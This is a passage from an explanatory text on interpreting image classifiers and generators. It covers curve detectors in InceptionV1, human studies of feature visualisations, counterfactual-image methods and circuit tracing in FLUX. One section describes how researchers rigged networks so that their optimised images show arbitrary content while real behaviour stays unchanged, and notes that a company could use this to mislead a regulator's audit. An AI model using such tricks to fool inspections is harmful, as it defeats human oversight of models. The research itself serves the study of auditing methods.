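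This covers much more of the unit's behaviour than a few top examples would. It also revealed a difficulty, because strong activations are so rare that weak ones make up much of the unit's output. When the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, since a further analysis revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as having none.

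That further analysis is open to doubt. It produces an optimised image for the units in the layer below that contributed to the response. Many of those units respond to lines and short curves, so the image may well look like a curve even if the photograph barely contains one. The classifier, like the segmentation network in the church experiment, was used to help check its own results. A second person could have relabelled the disputed photographs without seeing the analysis.

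Drawings avoid the labelling problem, because the program that draws each curve uses an exact radius and angle. The researchers varied both and recorded each unit's response. The curves that most strongly activated a unit resembled its optimised image, and some raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

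The researchers also used drawings to test a rival explanation. Curve units respond weakly to straight edges, so they might respond to any shape that runs in the right direction. The researchers drew sharp corners and rounded them off in steps. A corner activated a unit when one of its sides lay along the unit's preferred curve, and the strongest response grew with every step towards a smooth arc. If the units responded only to direction, rounding the corner should not have increased the response so consistently.

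The same drawings exposed a flaw in the units, whose activations could move by several standard deviations after barely visible changes in angle or curvature. "Curve detector" therefore describes a unit's overall response well but is less reliable for predicting its response to a particular curve.

In another test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the units. That unit's activation gradually faded, and the unit with the neighbouring angle became active. A unit that responded to the texture of fur would have been much less sensitive to rotation. Olah and colleagues write that the units together cover all 360 degrees, but the responses to drawings have two large gaps near the top of the circle and smaller ones near the bottom. Other units, which respond to curves at two angles, help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that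 sparse autoencoders found further curve detectors in the gaps, as features rather than single units. These findings do little to weaken the meaning claim about the original ten units, but a location claim, that InceptionV1 represents curves only in those ten units, would be false.

### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

None of these tests shows how the network computes the response, so Olah and colleagues examined the weights. A small grid of weights, here 5 by 5, connects a unit in one layer to a unit in the next, with one weight for each relative position. Mixed3b receives input from an earlier set of simpler curve detectors. When an earlier and a later unit prefer the same angle, the positive weights form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The later unit therefore becomes most active when the earlier one has responded all along an arc. Earlier units that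 prefer the opposite angle have negative weights in the same places. The whole pattern rotates with the later unit's preferred angle.

This is direct evidence for a pathway claim, and it requires no output, since the weights are the same for every input. The evidence is incomplete, though, because many smaller weights also feed into the curve units, and the researchers do not know what those weights do. The grids also combine two successive operations into one, omitting the step between them where the network replaces negative values with zero.

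The curve units connect to later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, with the weights arranged as one would expect. This is evidence that those later units use the curve units' output, but it doesn't show that any of the network's labels depends on the curve units. Removing the ski-resort units from the scene classifier showed that a label depended on those units, but not how they affected it.

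The most demanding test was to rebuild the curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network according to their theory, without training it or copying weights from InceptionV1. Olah explains in his slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. In the theory, simple edge filters combine into rough lines, rough lines into clean lines and short curves, and these into full curves. Most of the units are rotated copies of one another, which reduced the number of separate things to explain by a factor of about 50. The finished circuit has about 50,000 weights.

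The researchers then showed drawn curves to both networks and compared the activations. The hand-written units responded much as the trained ones did across a range of radii and angles.

A mistaken theory would probably have failed this test, because five layers built on an imagined pattern in the weights would be unlikely to end in units that prefer the right curve at the right angle. The result is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same method, since programmers have written quite different algorithms that detect curves. The stronger evidence for that is in the trained weights, where the researchers had already found the arrangement they later wrote by hand, and the two pieces of evidence are much more convincing together than either is alone.

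The hand-written version handled colours and textures less well than the original. A close match on clean drawings therefore leaves part of the trained units' ability unexplained, and that part may come from some of the small weights that nobody understood. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers can also replace part of the original network with a hand-written imitation. They can then make a harder comparison by counting how many photographs the whole network still labels correctly.

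InceptionV1 outputs only scores for labels, but the researchers could compare the hand-written units with the trained ones in detail because they chose thousands of inputs with known properties. Each unit has a map of its responses, with the curve's radius on one axis and its angle on the other, and anyone can see whether two maps have the same shape.

### From curves to dog heads

The team expected the curve units to take a week, but spent months on them. Curves were also unusually convenient to study, because a program can draw one from two numbers, and nobody has a similar method for drawing snow.

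For more complex units, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model, such as a dog's head, from many angles. One unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 is most active on photographs of dogs, and Olah asks how anyone could tell that it detects heads, rather than just snouts or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Its optimised image shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head. This is evidence against the two simpler explanations, but it has the same weakness as all evidence from optimised images.

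Olah also reports that when he and his colleagues removed a unit for heads and necks that face right, the network mislabelled animals facing right. The network still output only a label, but the prediction was much more specific than a drop in accuracy on ski resorts, because general damage to the network would not depend on which way an animal was facing. The researchers got this precision by sorting the photographs by direction, which is not one of the labels.

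The researchers misnamed some units and could not name others. Unit 406, in the layer after the curve detectors, seemed to detect upward curves but also responded, puzzlingly, at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans from an oblique viewpoint, so the researchers now regard it as a detector of tilted circles. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found nothing that these have in common. In his slides, Olah estimates that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80 percent coverage in the early layers. This estimate is the team's own judgement, and most of those units did not go through tests like those for curves.

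### Asking people to predict a unit's response

The curve units were promising from the start. To find out how well people can understand a typical unit, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues sampled units at random from nine layers of InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They reasoned that anyone who understands what activates a unit should be able to predict how its activation will change when part of a photograph is hidden.

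For each unit, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. A program tried every position and kept two versions, the one with the highest remaining activation and the one with the lowest. Participants saw both versions and chose the one they thought the "machine" would favour. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. Beside the two versions, most participants also saw nine reference images that were supposed to reveal what the unit responds to. There were five groups:

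- One group saw optimised images.
- One saw the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most.
- One saw five such photographs and four optimised images.
- One saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.
- One saw no reference images.

The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and more than 12,000 trials. The researchers chose five quality checks before collecting the data, and they analysed 7,350 trials from the 250 workers who passed and from two of the researchers. Participants chose correctly about 67 percent of the time with optimised images, 66 to 67 percent with the other kinds of reference image, and 60 percent with no reference images. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

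People who had no information about the unit were right 60 percent of the time, presumably because they guessed that a machine would prefer a photograph with its main object visible. The researchers tested this guess as a fixed rule, and it scored 63 percent, as did a rule that always covered the patch with less contrast. Optimised images raised accuracy to 67 percent, which improved the odds of a correct answer only from 1.5 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Without the group that saw no references, 67 percent against a chance level of 50 would have looked like much better evidence of understanding.

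Carelessness probably doesn't explain the result, because the two researchers who took the test knew exactly how it worked and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers. The task may partly explain it, since a square of fixed size can't neatly cover every kind of thing a unit might respond to. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

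Participants' scores varied a great deal from unit to unit. They did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, scored below chance on another, and were close to chance or only a little above it on most. Months of work on ten well-chosen units in the same network had produced a theory good enough to rebuild them, whereas people who looked at nine images of a random unit for a few seconds learned very little. So even within InceptionV1, whether people can verify what a classifier's units do depends on the unit and on how much work they are prepared to do.

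If a participant can't predict a unit's response, the reference images may be uninformative, or the unit may not respond to any one thing that a person could recognise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) helps separate these explanations by repeating the task with only units in the output layer. Each of these units gives the score for one label, such as "white shark", so the units were known to have a meaning. The 174 participants judged units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which is a newer design.

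Participants did significantly better with images from the new method, MACO, than with no images. Optimised images made by the earlier study's method gave no significant improvement. So the quality of the images was part of the problem, at least for these units. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the other two networks.

Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In a large modern network, the usual procedure adds many strong fine waves, and the result looks like noise to a person. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average for natural photographs and adjusts only the phases, which people mostly rely on to recognize objects.

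MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise at each step, which makes the result look more natural. When Fel and colleagues left these steps out for another vision transformer, the average score for the intended label rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images looked less like real examples of the label. The more readable images were therefore far from maximizing the score. What viewers see depends on both the unit and the restrictions imposed to make the image readable. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image need not be a good explanation.

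### Optimised images that mislead

An optimised image can also be perfectly readable and still misrepresent what a unit responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering InceptionV1. They connected a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts to a new unit through a switch, a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images with 99.49 percent accuracy. The switch passes on the feather unit's response when the input is a photograph, and the doughnut unit's response when it is an image from the optimisation procedure. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in practical use of the network, but its optimised image shows a doughnut.

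The researchers installed such a switch for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could make the optimised images show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa. They changed the optimised images of a second network, ResNet-50, without using a switch. Optimised images usually produce far higher activations than photographs do, so the researchers added filters that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph causes. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same optimised image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

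Someone would have to build these tricks deliberately, as a company might if a regulator audited its model by looking at optimised images. To see whether ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They took the optimised image for a label, say "cat", and measured how closely the activations it caused in each layer resembled those from photographs of cats. On their scale, two photographs with the same label score 1 and two with different labels score 0. The optimised images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

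Some of this difference is expected, because optimised images have strange colours and textures, and early layers respond to those. But the mismatch continued into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where a good optimised picture of a cat should produce a response similar to that for a photograph of a cat. An optimised image is an out-of-range input, much as a door in the sky is an out-of-range intervention on a generator. It can show what would activate a unit most strongly without showing how the network handles photographs.

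Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images produce a unit's lowest and highest activations is generally not enough to predict its response to other images. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 for one image and 1 for its optimised image, and all other images fall in between. One such unit might respond at 0.9 to almost every photograph and another at 0.1, even though both have the same optimised image. Someone who knows only the two extremes can do no better than guess 0.5 every time, which limits the error to half the range. The proof covers neural networks in general and even much simpler functions. Accurate prediction is guaranteed only under very strong assumptions, for example that the activation rises linearly with a single number.

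The theorem is about what an optimised image can guarantee. It does not show that training often produces units like the two in the example, and other evidence can rule them out, as the sorted photographs and the drawings did for the curve detectors by covering strong, weak and absent responses. Photographs would also expose the feather unit, because the ones that activate it most show no doughnuts. But Geirhos and colleagues note that someone with access to a network can also manipulate its most activating photographs.

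They recommend optimised images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. Olah and colleagues had written in 2020 that the images establish a causal link. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares them to variable names in a computer program, which are useful hints about what each variable holds. Olah still regards the images as evidence of some kinds of cause, but not as decisive evidence of what a unit does.

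### Automated checks and newer networks

More recent work tries to check many labels without asking people about each unit. The procedure in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives each proposed label to a text-to-image model, which produces a set of pictures. It then measures the unit's average activation, a, on the pictures for each label and computes

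score = (a for this label − lowest a for any label) / (highest a for any label − lowest a for any label)

If the averages range from 0.2 to 1.0 and the pictures of dogs average 0.8, the label "dog" scores 0.75. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) likewise builds inputs from a proposed concept and tests whether the unit responds.

This tests the label on new pictures and rejects labels unrelated to the unit. But the highest-scoring label on the list gets a 1 by definition, even if the unit's averages range only from 0.50 to 0.51. A label that is too narrow can also score well, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to all pets.

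Generated pictures also tend to show objects in their usual surroundings. A picture of an aeroplane often includes sky, so a unit that responds to sky can seem to fit the label "aeroplane". *LINE* (2026) addresses this by using an image generator to remove only the labelled object from a real photograph, then measuring how far the unit's activation falls. If the activation drops sharply when the aeroplane is removed and the sky remains, the sky was not the main cause. This reasoning depends on the generator changing nothing else. A person can check that by comparing the two pictures, but may miss small changes.

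The result of any such check depends on the choice of test images, just as the BERT neuron seemed to represent something different in each collection of text. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses when a label is correct with high probability and how stable labels are when the test images change. Like the other automated checks, this analysis helps check meaning claims but not use claims.

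*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and Goetschalckx, 2026) again used human participants, but compared a wider range of networks, six vision transformers in all. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were general-purpose models that other systems build on, such as CLIP and DINOv3. In one test, people predicted where a feature would be active in a new image, and in the other, they described what the feature represented. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

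People consistently understood the features of the general-purpose models less well than those of the label-trained models of the same size. The two tests ranked the models similarly, and a model's ranking was unrelated to its performance on other tasks. If networks that all take images as input differ this much, a difference found between one classifier and one generator could easily be specific to those two networks rather than typical of classifiers and generators.

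None of these studies tests whether people can predict how a change inside a generator will alter its pictures, so their results can't be compared directly with Zimmermann and colleagues' result. People who look at a picture of a church with its trees removed already see the effect of the intervention. For a fair comparison, they would have to predict the effect beforehand. Researchers could show them nine pictures in which a unit is highly active, then a new picture with two marked regions, and ask which region will change more when the unit is removed. As in the classifier experiment, one group should see no reference pictures, because people might do well simply by guessing that the largest object will change, and only that group's score would show this.

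## Using a generator to show what a classifier responds to

A classifier returns only scores, but researchers can use a generator to show what affects them. The generator edits a photograph until the classifier's label changes, and people compare the edited version, called a counterfactual image, with the original to see what made the difference. For example, if the label changes from "cat" to "dog" when the generator opens the cat's mouth, the classifier probably responds to open mouths.

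This is still an experiment on the classifier, but it changes the input rather than an internal activation, so it tests a use claim about a visible feature, such as an open mouth, rather than about a unit.

### Training the generator with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a method of this kind. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one visible attribute and little else. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained only to imitate photographs, so it may leave out details that matter to a particular classifier, such as small signs of disease in a retinal photograph.

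The researchers therefore included a finished classifier, C, in the generator's training. An encoder turns a photograph x into a vector, and the generator uses this vector and the classifier's output C(x) to rebuild the photograph as x′. Training minimises

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The first term rewards pictures that a discriminator can't tell from photographs, and the second keeps the generator's behaviour smooth. L_rec penalises visible differences between x and x′. L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for x′ and x, which is zero when they are identical. If the classifier gives a photograph of a retina a 90 percent chance of disease but gives the rebuilt picture only 10 percent, L_cls is about 1.76, however similar the two pictures look. The generator can lower L_cls only by restoring whatever the classifier responded to.

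### Finding the coordinates that change the score

To find what makes the classifier label an image "dog", the researchers start with images that it labels "cat". A search procedure raises and lowers each style coordinate in each image and records the change in the "dog" score. It discards coordinates that increase the average score whether they are raised or lowered, then selects the remaining one with the largest average effect. It sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest, so that later coordinates can account for images that earlier ones did not.

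Because the researchers set the coordinate themselves, the average change in score estimates the coordinate's average causal effect. They can be confident that the coordinate changes the score, but to conclude that the classifier responds to open mouths, they also have to know that the coordinate opens mouths and changes nothing else that affects the score.

### How often the label changed

The researchers tested whether changing up to ten coordinates could flip the classifier's label on each of 1,000 random images. They compared StylEx with the same search on a generator trained without the classifier, and with an older method that selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the two labels.

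| Classifier | StylEx | Generator trained without the classifier | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Including the classifier in the generator's training was essential for retinas, because the generator trained without it produced only healthy ones, but it made almost no difference for faces. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the images. Changing 40 flipped it on 94 percent.

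The 100 percent result for retinas calls for some caution because the same classifier shaped the generator and measured the result, much as one segmentation network both chose the tree units and counted the trees. A generator trained to preserve a classifier's score might learn to add patterns that affect the score but are too faint for people to notice. *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) reports that the retinal edits included hard exudates, a well-known sign of the disease, so the generator had learned at least some of the right details. Showing the edited retinas to a second classifier would be a more direct check.

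### What people saw in the edits

The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right half the time. With StylEx's top six coordinates, participants were right 98 percent of the time for perceived age, 96 percent for perceived gender, 93 percent for cats and dogs, and 92 percent for leaves. Other participants described each change in one to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate in the age classifier.

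This task is easier than the one Zimmermann and colleagues set, because participants only had to recognise a change, not predict how the network would respond to it. Recognising an attribute doesn't show that it has much effect on the classifier. In the leaf results, people recognised the older method's attributes 91 percent of the time, almost as often as StylEx's, but those attributes flipped the label on only 14.6 percent of images.

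Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, repeated both studies with 30 people each and got similar scores, 94 percent for gender and 98 percent for age. They also found the same top attributes for the age classifier, using the original researchers' trained weights. They did not have time to test whether including the classifier in training helps. Another replication, also called *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained its own models on smaller images and supported the main claims "to a certain degree". Its pictures became less realistic as more attributes were edited, which is a reason to be wary of edits that need 40 coordinates.

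### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

StylEx is most useful when nobody knows what a classifier responds to. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied it to eight medical tasks, such as predicting low haemoglobin from a photograph of the outside of the eye. A panel that included doctors and social scientists then discussed StylEx's edits to the images. Some attributes were already familiar to the doctors, such as the spokes of a cortical cataract, which raised the predicted chance of cataract.

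One attribute for low haemoglobin appeared to be thicker, denser eyeliner. The panel suggested the classifier had picked up a confounder, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The same edit also raised the predicted chance that the person was female.

Without the pictures, few people would have thought of eyeliner. But the finding is about the classifier rather than the disease, since the method, as Lang and Mosseri write, "explains a classifier, not reality". The finding also depends on the panel having correctly identified what changed, because the edit might also have darkened the eyelashes or altered the shape of the eyelid. Researchers could check whether the classifier responds to eyeliner by photographing the same eyes with and without it. They wouldn't need a generator to do this.

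Such checks are harder when nobody can name the attribute. In some cases, the experts could see that a picture had changed but couldn't describe the change clearly or explain why it mattered.

### Separating what affects the label from what does not

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, give a mathematical version of the idea. Their generator g builds a picture from two groups of numbers, α and β. The numbers in α should affect the classifier's label Y, and those in β should affect only other aspects of the picture. Training chooses the generator that maximises

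C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

C measures the causal influence of α on the label, and D measures how closely the generated pictures match the distribution of real ones, p(X). The weight λ sets the balance between them.

For C, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use the mutual information I(α; Y), which is how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about the label. Mutual information normally measures only correlation. Here, α and β are independent and nothing earlier in the model influences α, so observing a value of α gives the same label probabilities as setting α to that value, and P(y | α) equals P(y | do(α)). They note that this causal reading depends on their modelling assumptions.

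A simple case shows what the formula rewards. Suppose two numbers describe each face: x₁ is how light the hair is and x₂ is how much makeup the person wears. They are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The classifier's score depends only on aᵀx, where a = (1, 0), so only hair matters. The vector a is the classifier's normal vector, the direction at right angles to the boundary between its two labels. Without noise, a linear generator produces

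x = w_α α + w_β β

where α and β are also independent with variance 1. If w_α and w_β have length 1 and are at right angles, the generated faces match the real ones perfectly, whichever way the pair is turned. The influence term therefore decides the direction. If w_α is at an angle θ to a, then

aᵀx = α cos θ − β sin θ

Suppose the classifier answers "blond" whenever this is above zero. At θ = 45°, α provides only 0.28 bits of information about the label, and increasing α both lightens the hair and adds makeup, so a viewer can't tell which change affects the classifier's answer. At θ = 0°, α provides one full bit, which determines the label completely. It now changes only the hair, and β changes only the makeup. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove more generally that, for data with any number of independent dimensions and any λ above zero, w_α lines up with a and the other directions are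 at right angles to it.

For a classifier that requires two conditions at once, the two terms conflict. If λ is small, two α factors point in the direction that changes the label most, so they show nearly the same thing. A larger λ makes them differ more.

The researchers also tried the method on real classifiers, using neural networks as generators. For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, changing α opened and closed the loops that separate the two digits, while changing the β factors altered features such as thickness and slant. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, replacing an α factor with a random value made the classifier much less accurate, but doing the same to a β factor made almost no difference.

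### When two attributes change together

The proof for the linear case assumes that attributes are uncorrelated, but in photographs of faces they often are not. Suppose hair lightness and makeup now have a correlation of 0.8. To match the real faces, the generator must reproduce their covariance matrix Σ:

Σ = w_α w_αᵀ + w_β w_βᵀ

If β has no effect on the label, then w_βᵀa = 0. Multiplying both sides by a gives

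Σa = w_α (w_αᵀa)

so w_α is proportional to Σa, which is (1, 0.8), and no longer to a. Each step that lightens the hair now also adds 0.8 of a step of makeup, although the classifier ignores makeup. The generator has done exactly what the formula asks, and the picture still misleads.

Real generators have the same problem. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) examines a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair correlates with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Some fast counterfactual methods changed the person's apparent gender along with the hair colour. The paper proposes DiDAE, a method for separating such changes.

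A small side effect of an edit can make an explanation wrong. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a face just below a classifier's threshold for "old". An edit to another attribute also makes the person look slightly older, which pushes the face over the threshold, and the explanation credits the edited attribute instead of age. The paper suggests a partial remedy, which is to train the generator to control attributes separately, though this works only for attributes that someone has thought to list. For example, a generator that learns to control only age may add grey hair whenever it makes someone older, but training it to control the two separately discourages it from mixing them.

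Separating attributes completely also has a drawback, because it can produce combinations that hardly ever occur, and the classifier's response to those may reveal little about how it treats ordinary photographs. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets users switch attributes on and off but deliberately preserves the correlations between them. This keeps the pictures plausible but makes it harder to tell whether a classifier responds to one attribute or to another that usually accompanies it.

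### Changed labels that do not carry over

Many newer methods use diffusion models. *FiRe* (2026) explains that one of them, DiME, uses the classifier to guide the denoising process, so that each step moves the picture towards the desired label. The resulting picture usually looks realistic, but the label may still have changed because of a quirk in the classifier that has little to do with what people see.

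Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested for this by training a copy of the classifier to imitate the original from different starting weights. If an edit reflects something general about how the classifier works, it should usually change the copy's label too. On ordinary photographs, DiME flipped the "smiling" label every time, and 91 percent of the flips carried over to the copy. They then trained another classifier on photographs in which a copyright tag in the corner was correlated with smiling. DiME flipped this classifier's label on 88.5 percent of images, but only 12.4 percent of those flips carried over. Judged by the 88.5 percent flip rate alone, the method would have seemed to work well.

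Their own method, SCE, searches for edits with a smoothed copy of the classifier, where such quirks have less effect. On the photographs with copyright tags, it flipped 94 percent of labels, and all of those flips carried over. The test somewhat favours SCE, because SCE finds edits with one imitation of the classifier and the test checks them with another.

A second test avoids this weakness. Because the researchers had planted the copyright tag, they knew what the edits should reveal. A simulated user who knew the right answers used the edits to correct the training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. Its errors on photographs without the planted correlation fell by 69.6 percent with SCE's edits and by 3 percent with DiME's. For microscope images of tissue, where the planted clue was the hospital that each image came from, SCE's edits reduced errors by only 22 percent.

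SCE also produces a second edit that must differ from the first. For a classifier of blond hair, one edit darkened the hair and the other changed features associated with men or women, for example by adding a beard. If the label changes although the hair stays blond, hair colour can't be the reason. Several different edits therefore help to separate correlated attributes, provided the generator can change one without the other.

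### What the generator cannot draw

An edit that changes the label is evidence that the classifier responds to something the edit changed. Failing to find such an edit is much weaker evidence that the classifier ignores an attribute, because the generator may be unable to draw that attribute. The retinal generator trained without the classifier never flipped a label, although the disease was visible in the photographs and the classifier could detect it. The church generator rarely draws people, so it would be equally useless for testing whether a classifier responds to them.

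Including the classifier in training helps, and *DiffEx* (2025) does this with a diffusion model for microscope images of cells. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) instead uses generators with much broader training, Stable Diffusion 3 for faces and a specialised model for tissue, which avoids training a new generator for every classifier. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) has a vision-language model list attributes to test, from general ones like "beard" to specific ones like "goatee". The list covers more possibilities than the older GAN methods did, but a classifier may respond to something that isn't on the list or has no name.

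A better generator doesn't remove all the ambiguity. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a picture reflects the classifier, what the generator has learned about how images look, or a side effect of the search. It adds that a highly realistic picture may even hide the evidence the classifier used. Running the same search with two generators trained on different data would help, since an attribute that appears in both sets of edits is less likely to be an artifact of either generator.

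### From the picture back to the units

Even a perfect edit shows little about how the classifier works inside. Suppose that adding only eyeliner raises the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. One unit might respond to eyeliner, or hundreds might each respond to dark edges near an eyelid, and the edited picture and new score could be the same in both cases. To find an attribute, StylEx changes coordinates in the generator and never examines the classifier's units.

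Researchers could still use the edited pictures to study units. They could record every unit's activation for the same eye with and without eyeliner, and look for units that change consistently across many such pairs. They could then hold those units at their original values while the classifier processes the edited picture. If the predicted chance of low haemoglobin no longer rises, the classifier relies on those units to respond to the edit. To claim that the units stand for eyeliner, researchers would also have to show that the units do not respond to other dark lines, which they could test by drawing some.

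## Tracing circuits in the FLUX image generator

Mazur and colleagues tried to trace how FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator with 12 billion weights, turns a prompt into a picture. They looked for circuits, which are chains of features that lead, for example, from the words "stop sign" in a prompt to a feature for red in the picture. Claims about circuits are pathway claims, and the researchers tested them mainly by changing features and asking people what had happened to the picture.

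An earlier circuit study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025), ablated parts of a much smaller face generator and measured how far its performance fell. This drop is as ambiguous as a drop in a classifier's accuracy, even though the model produces pictures.

### Four steps from noise to picture

FLUX.1[schnell] is a diffusion model that needs only four denoising steps and runs the same network at each one. A number called the seed fixes the random noise it starts from. The same prompt and seed produce the same image, so if a researcher changes one feature and repeats the run, any difference between the two images comes from that change.

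The network has 57 blocks. In the first 19, it keeps two sets of activations, called streams. The image stream has a vector for each of 1,024 patches of the picture, and the text stream has one for each of 512 positions in the prompt. The streams exchange information only through attention, a sublayer in which each position receives a weighted mixture of information from the other positions. A second sublayer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position on its own. Every sublayer adds its output to a running total that passes to the next block. The last 38 blocks merge the two streams.

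The effect of an intervention depends on the step at which it is made, as Tinaz and colleagues had shown in Stable Diffusion. They could roughly predict the positions of objects from activations in the very first step, before the model's estimate of the picture showed anything recognisable. Turning up an object's features in one quarter of the picture moved the object there only if they did it in the early steps. In the middle steps, turning up the features for books in the top-left quarter changed a tea cup into a book, while the book that filled most of the scene stayed where it was. They could still change the style at that stage, but in the last steps they could change only fine texture.

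### Features in earlier studies of image generators

Several groups had already used sparse autoencoders to find features in image generators. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. They generated two pictures, such as a pig and a bunny, from the same noise and transferred features from one run to the other. They scored each result by how well it matched the prompt of the run that supplied the features and by how much it differed from the original picture. In eight of nine kinds of edit, transferring sparse autoencoder features gave a better match for the same amount of change than transferring single neurons or whole activations.

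Deleting an object was the exception, because the object often moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing. Anyone who checked only its original location would have counted that as a success.

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX. Steering a feature for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person", so a steering test that fails on one prompt is weak evidence that the feature has the wrong name. Steering at every step produced visible flaws, so they steered only the first five of seven steps.

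Sometimes the steered picture reveals very little. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) describes a feature in Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose most activating pictures have different subjects but share a diagonal arrangement. Images optimised to activate it show strokes running from top left to bottom right. But strengthening the feature during generation produced fairly uniform grey-beige strokes, which were less informative. Here too, what activates a feature and what it causes are separate questions. The optimised images have the same weakness as those for classifiers, since they pushed the activation beyond its normal maximum of 3 to 4, to as high as 10.6.

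All of these methods connect a feature to the picture, but they don't show how one feature leads to another, because a sparse autoencoder decomposes the activations at a single point in the network and the MLPs between those points are nonlinear.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Mazur and colleagues used transcoders, which researchers had developed for tracing circuits in language models. A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for a sublayer. It predicts the sublayer's output from its input. Leaving out an adjustment for the denoising step, it computes

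z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂

where x is the input to the MLP and ŷ is the predicted output. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature and, as in a sparse autoencoder, most entries are zero. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, with 49,152 features apiece.

To test these stand-ins, they replaced all 32 MLPs with them at once and generated pictures for 512 prompts. In the examples they show, the pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

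An attribution graph shows how earlier features produce the value of one target feature, at one position and one denoising step. The researchers record a normal run of the network, then hold the attention weights and some scaling factors at their recorded values. With these fixed, every route from an earlier feature to the target consists only of multiplication and addition. The target's value before ReLU is then a sum:

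h = b + A₁ + A₂ + …, where Aᵢ = zᵢ × wᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of an earlier feature, and wᵢ is how much one unit of that activation raises or lowers the target. The constant b does not depend on the input. The sum also has terms for the transcoders' errors and for the original text and noise.

Suppose the target is a feature for red and the prompt is "a white stop sign". Using invented numbers, features active on the words "stop sign" contribute +9, features for white contribute −5, the errors and inputs add 2, and b is −1. The total is 5, so the red feature is active and the sign comes out red, despite the prompt. Without the contribution from "stop sign", the total would be −4, which ReLU would turn into zero. The contributions have the same signs in the real graph for this prompt, where the object's association with red outweighs the requested colour.

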